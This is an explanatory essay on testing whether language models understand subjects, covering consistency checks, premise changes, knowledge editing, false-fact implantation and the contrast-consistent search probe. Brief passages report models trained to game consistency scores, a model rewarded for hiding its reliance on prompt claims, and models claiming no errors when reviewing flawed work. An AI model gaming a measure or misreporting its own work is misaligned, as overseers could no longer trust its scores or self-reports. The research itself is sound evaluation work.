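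Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of a user's preferences from the middle layers of both copies, more accurately in the one trained on the program's recommendations. When they altered the estimate in that copy, its recommendations changed to some extent. An internal estimate that helps to produce a choice is more plausibly a belief than a percentage that the model only outputs. Similarly, a model's answer that there is a 90% chance that pasta takes longer to cook in La Paz would be more convincing if the model also allowed more time for the pasta when planning a dinner there in another chat.

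## How well can consistency separate understanding from heuristics?

Researchers can't conclude that a model understands a subject just because its answers are consistent, or that it lacks understanding just because they contradict each other. The reasons these inferences fail suggest a better test.

### Consistent without understanding

Ned Block's look-up-table machine is the extreme case. Its programmers list every conversation that could fit into, say, an hour, and store a sensible reply for each point. When someone types a question, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. If the programmers were careful, it would answer every question about La Paz correctly, including those about the sealed kitchen, and it would never contradict itself. But its programmers drew every conclusion in advance, so no context is ever new to it, and it doesn't meet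 the definition of understanding used here.

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there would still be too many sensible ones to store. A language model can't have stored a reply to every question, so it has to generalise somehow when it answers a new one. A published benchmark is much easier to store. CRTBench, for example, has only 1,750 questions. Fixed sets of test questions are therefore hard to trust, because a model could answer them from memory, as Block's machine would.

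A heuristic can also be perfectly consistent if a model applies it everywhere. Suppose a model's only rule is that boiling water is cooler in the mountains. It will answer that water in La Paz boils below 100 °C, answer "no" when asked whether it boils at 100 °C, and give the same answers in Spanish. It will also answer that a kitchen where water boils at 100 °C is not in the mountains, so it passes the checks for paraphrase, negation and contraposition. Its answer about the sealed kitchen is wrong but doesn't contradict its other answers. The car wash experiments exposed a rule of this kind by changing the distance and the goal, not by rewording the question.

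Developers can also train a model to score well on consistency. When Dragonevskiy penalised small models for incoherent credences, some became confident, coherent and wrong. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, had a related problem when they tried to make a model treat a false claim in its prompt as something it already knew. They measured how often the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt, then rewarded it for doing so. Its scores rose on other kinds of question too, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust. A high score might now mean only that the model has learned not to mention the prompt.

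### Searching for knowledge through consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used consistency to look for knowledge inside a model without an answer key, even when the model's output was false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the idea that truth follows rules that few other features of a text follow.

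The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The researchers run both through the model and record its internal numbers. They then subtract the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the words themselves don't give the answer away. A probe converts the numbers for each text into a probability that the text is true. If *p*₊ is the probability for "yes" and *p*₋ the probability for "no", training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

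(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by giving everything a probability of 0.5, so the second part penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. This second part is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for any bias towards one answer. In one model, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. However, the method only sorts answers into two groups and doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever labelling was more accurate.

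*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that these rules don't pick out knowledge. The probe could use any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It could set *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 for every question with an even number, and do the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the probe would get a perfect score of 0 without using anything about cats or mammals.

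The proof shows that such probes can exist, not that training would find them, so the team also ran experiments. They had a model called Chinchilla process film reviews and tested whether probes could classify each review as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word, some with 100% accuracy, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.

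Further consistency rules, such as transitivity, would probably exclude a random word like "bananas", because random labels on related statements soon conflict, but they would not exclude a character like Alice if her opinions were coherent. A model that predicts text has to represent what many different people believe, including people who are consistently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

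### People contradict themselves too

Contradictions don't prove a lack of understanding, since most people make them too. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

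Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Far fewer people make the mistake when they are asked how many out of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. Many people who get the original question wrong can therefore apply the rule when the wording makes it easier to see.

Wording can also reverse a decision. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds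 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Nobody concludes from this that they couldn't understand what it means to save 200 people out of 600.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses anthropofabulation, the bias of judging machines against an inflated view of human competence. This mistake is easy to make when a study has no human results, as with the potemkin tests and most of the consistency tests.

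A model's error still counts against it when people make the same error. A student who judges a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller has failed to apply a rule of probability, and understanding the rule includes applying it. The comparison with people shows only that one such failure isn't enough to conclude that the student, or the model, has no grasp of probability.

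### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern about where they will land. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. Their poor motor control may make them look ignorant. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines.

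Making allowances can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks that removing the vocal obstacle makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

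In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how much such obstacles matter. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on more and less demanding versions of the same tasks. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The demanding version requires the model to write the price of the coat. The easier version checks only whether the model gives a higher probability to the right answer, $1.50, than to the tempting one, $3. For grammar, the demanding version asks the model which of two sentences is more correct, while the easier version compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences.

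Models generally did better on less demanding versions of a task, and the difference was usually largest for the smallest models. The relation with size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested copies of one model saved during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

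A model that fails to answer "88 °C", roughly the boiling point of water in La Paz, might still understand how pressure affects boiling and only get the arithmetic wrong. Asking whether water there boils above or below 95 °C would remove most of the arithmetic, but a model that guesses would then be right half the time.

Researchers also have to decide which of a question's demands are irrelevant to understanding. Calculating an exact temperature has little to do with knowing why boiling water is cooler in La Paz. But noticing that air pressure matters is part of understanding the subject, and a question that mentioned pressure would no longer test whether the model notices.

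### Why change a premise?

Rewording a question usually doesn't change the underlying facts, so a model can answer consistently by applying any rule the same way each time. Changing a premise is more demanding because a reasoner should withdraw the conclusions that the new premise contradicts and keep the rest. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a selective requirement.

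Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model with understanding passes a rewording test 90% of the time, and a model with a heuristic passes it 80% of the time. If both kinds of model were equally likely to begin with, a pass raises the probability of understanding from 50% to only 53%, because

0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose a model with understanding passes a premise change 80% of the time, and a model using heuristics passes it 10% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a model has understanding to 89%. The premise change is more informative than the previous test, even though a model with understanding is more likely to fail the premise change than the previous test.

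An early way to change a premise was knowledge editing, which alters a model's parameters to replace a fact, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. Researchers usually checked that the edited model gave the new fact and that unrelated facts had not changed. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether the model gave the facts that should follow from the edit.

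Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then be Nicholas's brother too, and Nicholas's job should be among the professions of Prince's siblings. Since Prince founded Paisley Park Records, Nicholas should also be among the siblings of the label's founder. The edit should also apply to Prince under his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. But Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should stay the same.

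The team counted only edits that had worked and related facts the model already knew. Even so, average accuracy with three editing methods was only 38% to 66%. In most of the failures they examined, the model abstained or gave a new wrong answer rather than keeping its old one. Describing the change in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that", worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it beat one of the editing methods by 29 percentage points.

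These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-3. They also reflect the editing methods as much as the models. Editing one stored fact may bypass whatever connects it to other facts, and the models drew more of the conclusions that follow from a new fact when it was given in the prompt instead.

### Implanting a whole false world

Training a model on many documents that treat a false fact as true changes the model more thoroughly than editing or prompting does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working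 temperature.

The model trained on the documents usually applied such facts even in these indirect tasks, while edited models mostly did not. Prompted models applied them too, but often gave them up when challenged. Giving up a false claim is sensible, so this isn't a failure of understanding. The documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so the model trained on them may have read some of the conclusions instead of drawing them.

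The most revealing false fact was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems and even to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. The model's conclusions had changed consistently across quite distant subjects, but which law of gravity it accepted still depended on the task.

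### Changing the premises in the prompt

Researchers can test how a model revises its answers by giving it premises and then changing one, which requires no retraining. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) does this with short logic problems and measures two opposite mistakes. Inertia is the share of answers that should change but don't. Over-flip is the share that change when they should stay the same. Both count only problems the model got right at first.

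Qwen3-1.7B had an inertia rate of 60% and an over-flip rate of zero. It revised correctly whenever a new premise supported the conclusion, but never when a premise was removed or a new one contradicted the conclusion. A smaller model answered "uncertain" to every revised problem, so it seemed good at giving up conclusions that had lost their support. Dhanda tested only four small models, on 20 or 30 problems each, so the measures are more useful than the scores.

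*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, on conversations that reveal one fact at a time. The facts are about nonsense words such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on knowing, for example, that penguins don't fly. A conversation might establish that Kitylus normally glow and that something is a Kitylu, then reveal that this one is an exception. Nearly all the models were better at handling facts that supported their current answer than facts that undermined it. Several recognised that a new fact weakened the conclusion but kept it anyway.

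Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, a model that simply preferred to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern, because "yes" remains correct after a supporting fact but not after an undermining one. Difficulty also depends on the kind of rule. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 correctly judged whether the conclusion held only 64.3% of the time in the easier conversations about rules with exceptions, compared with 93.0% and 96.6% in the two easier versions about categories that inherit properties from larger categories.

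Nonsense words prevent recall, but they also remove the knowledge that a model would normally use. Another test is to give the model a premise that conflicts with real knowledge. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used everyday language to describe worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one of them, force equals mass times velocity, so a cart stops as soon as nobody is pushing it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the rules, put them in a usable form and predict what would happen in new situations. Each stage ran in a new session that received the model's earlier output.

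The models passed all the required stages in 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world with changes to four areas of physics. In that last world, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they reverted to real physics. When the models reviewed their own work, they reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

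*QuantiPhy* (2025) found a similar bias towards realistic values in models that interpret video. The researchers multiplied a physical quantity given in the question by factors from 0.001 to 700, and the correct answers scaled with it, but the models' answers stayed close to what would be normal in the real world. The largest factors make this a harsh test, since a person who read that a ball was 700 times its normal size might reasonably suspect a misprint.

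A model can also follow a new premise too closely. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes models that ignored the premise and used what they had learned in training, and others that relied so heavily on the premise that they failed to use knowledge they still needed. Simple further training didn't fix this, because it taught the models shortcuts or damaged what they knew.

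Open questions are closer to ordinary use but much harder to grade. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6 out of 100. Among the weak answers, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 38.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's strayed from the premise. Gaps in the chain of causes were more common, at 49% to 70% depending on the model. However, these questions have no single right answer, and the score depends partly on how many expected points an answer covers. Without scores for people, it is hard to know whether 64.6 is low.

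### A combined test for boiling water

The following test combines these methods and is meant to show whether a model understands how air pressure affects boiling. It does not come from a published study, and nobody has run it.

Researchers would first test each fact on its own. They would ask, in separate sessions and in several forms, whether water boils at a lower temperature when air pressure is lower, whether air pressure is lower at high altitude, and whether La Paz is at high altitude. A model that lacks one of these facts may fail later questions for that reason alone.

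The next questions are unfamiliar applications that don't mention air pressure. Suppose a kettle has a thermostat that cuts the power when the water reaches 95 °C. In La Paz the kettle would never switch off, because water boils there at about 88 °C and can't get hotter in an open kettle. Wax that melts at 93 °C would also stay solid in a pan of boiling water there. Few cookbooks cover either case. Each question needs its own session, so that an earlier answer can't serve as a hint.

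The researchers would then add a misleading cue that should not change the answer, for example that the flame is as high as it will go and the water is boiling furiously. Some copies of the question would instead include a neutral detail of the same length, such as the colour of the pan, to check that any change in the answer comes from the cue and not from the extra words.

After that, the air pressure changes. The sealed kitchen in La Paz is at sea-level pressure, and another kitchen, on the coast, has enough air pumped out to match the normal pressure in La Paz. A rule about mountains gives the wrong answer in both. In the sealed kitchen, the kettle should now switch off and the wax should melt. Two answers should stay the same. A pressure cooker still speeds up cooking, and a higher flame still doesn't make boiling water hotter.

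A model would get credit for a changed answer only if it was right both before and after the change. Otherwise, a model that assumed all boiling water was at 100 °C would be right about the sealed kitchen by accident. The wording should vary too, since a model could link the words "sea level" to "100 °C" without using the pressure. Some versions could give only a barometer reading.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out that a changed premise requires a model to interpret the change and then work out its consequences. Researchers could therefore ask the model in a separate session whether the pressure in the sealed kitchen is higher or lower than outside. A model that gets this wrong has misread the change, which is a different problem from failing to connect pressure with boiling.

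Finally, people should take the same test with the same answer options. People would remember earlier questions, so different people would have to answer different versions, as in the disease experiment. That design compares groups, so it can't show how often each person would be inconsistent. The most useful comparison would be with people who know the separate facts.

The table gives invented scores, showing the percentage of right answers we might expect from three imaginary models. "Recall" can state the separate facts but treats all boiling water as 100 °C. "Heuristic" uses the rule that boiling water is cooler in the mountains. "Understanding" connects temperature with pressure but makes occasional mistakes.

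| Task (invented scores) | Recall | Heuristic | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the separate facts | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Give consistent answers to rewordings | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Apply the facts in La Paz | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Apply them despite a misleading cue | 5% | 55% | 88% |
| Change the right answers with the pressure | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| Keep the answers that should stay | 90% | 90% | 90% |

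Rewording the question doesn't separate recall, the heuristic and understanding. The applications expose recall, but a model using the heuristic would do as well on them as one that understands. The misleading cue may expose the heuristic, but only if it is strong enough to compete with the word "mountains". The change in pressure is the clearest test. A model could pass it by changing its answer whenever a question mentions a change, but it would then get the pressure cooker and the flame in the last row wrong.

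A real model would probably fall in between. Suppose it scored 45% on the pressure changes. If people who knew the separate facts also scored about 45%, it would be unfair to conclude that the model, unlike them, had no understanding of boiling. If they scored 90%, the model would clearly be missing something. Repeating the questions with a reminder about air pressure would help show whether the model can't make the connection or just doesn't make it without prompting.

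The test would need to cover more than one subject, and its questions would have to stay unpublished until models took it. An extra version could reverse the law, so that water boiled at a higher temperature when pressure was lower. The kettle in La Paz would switch off and the wax would melt, and the model could not have learned those answers from a cookbook. But Zhang's results suggest that some models would revert to real physics, so failing the reversed version would be weaker evidence about a model's understanding of boiling than failing the sealed kitchen version.

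A model might pass every test by using a rule that links pressure to temperature. If the rule worked however researchers described or changed the pressure, it would not be a heuristic as defined here, because it would depend on what makes the answers right. Someone who thinks understanding requires the right internal process could still want more evidence. To get it, researchers could overwrite the model's internal representation of the air pressure and check whether its answers about the kettle and the wax change together while its answer about the pressure cooker stays the same.
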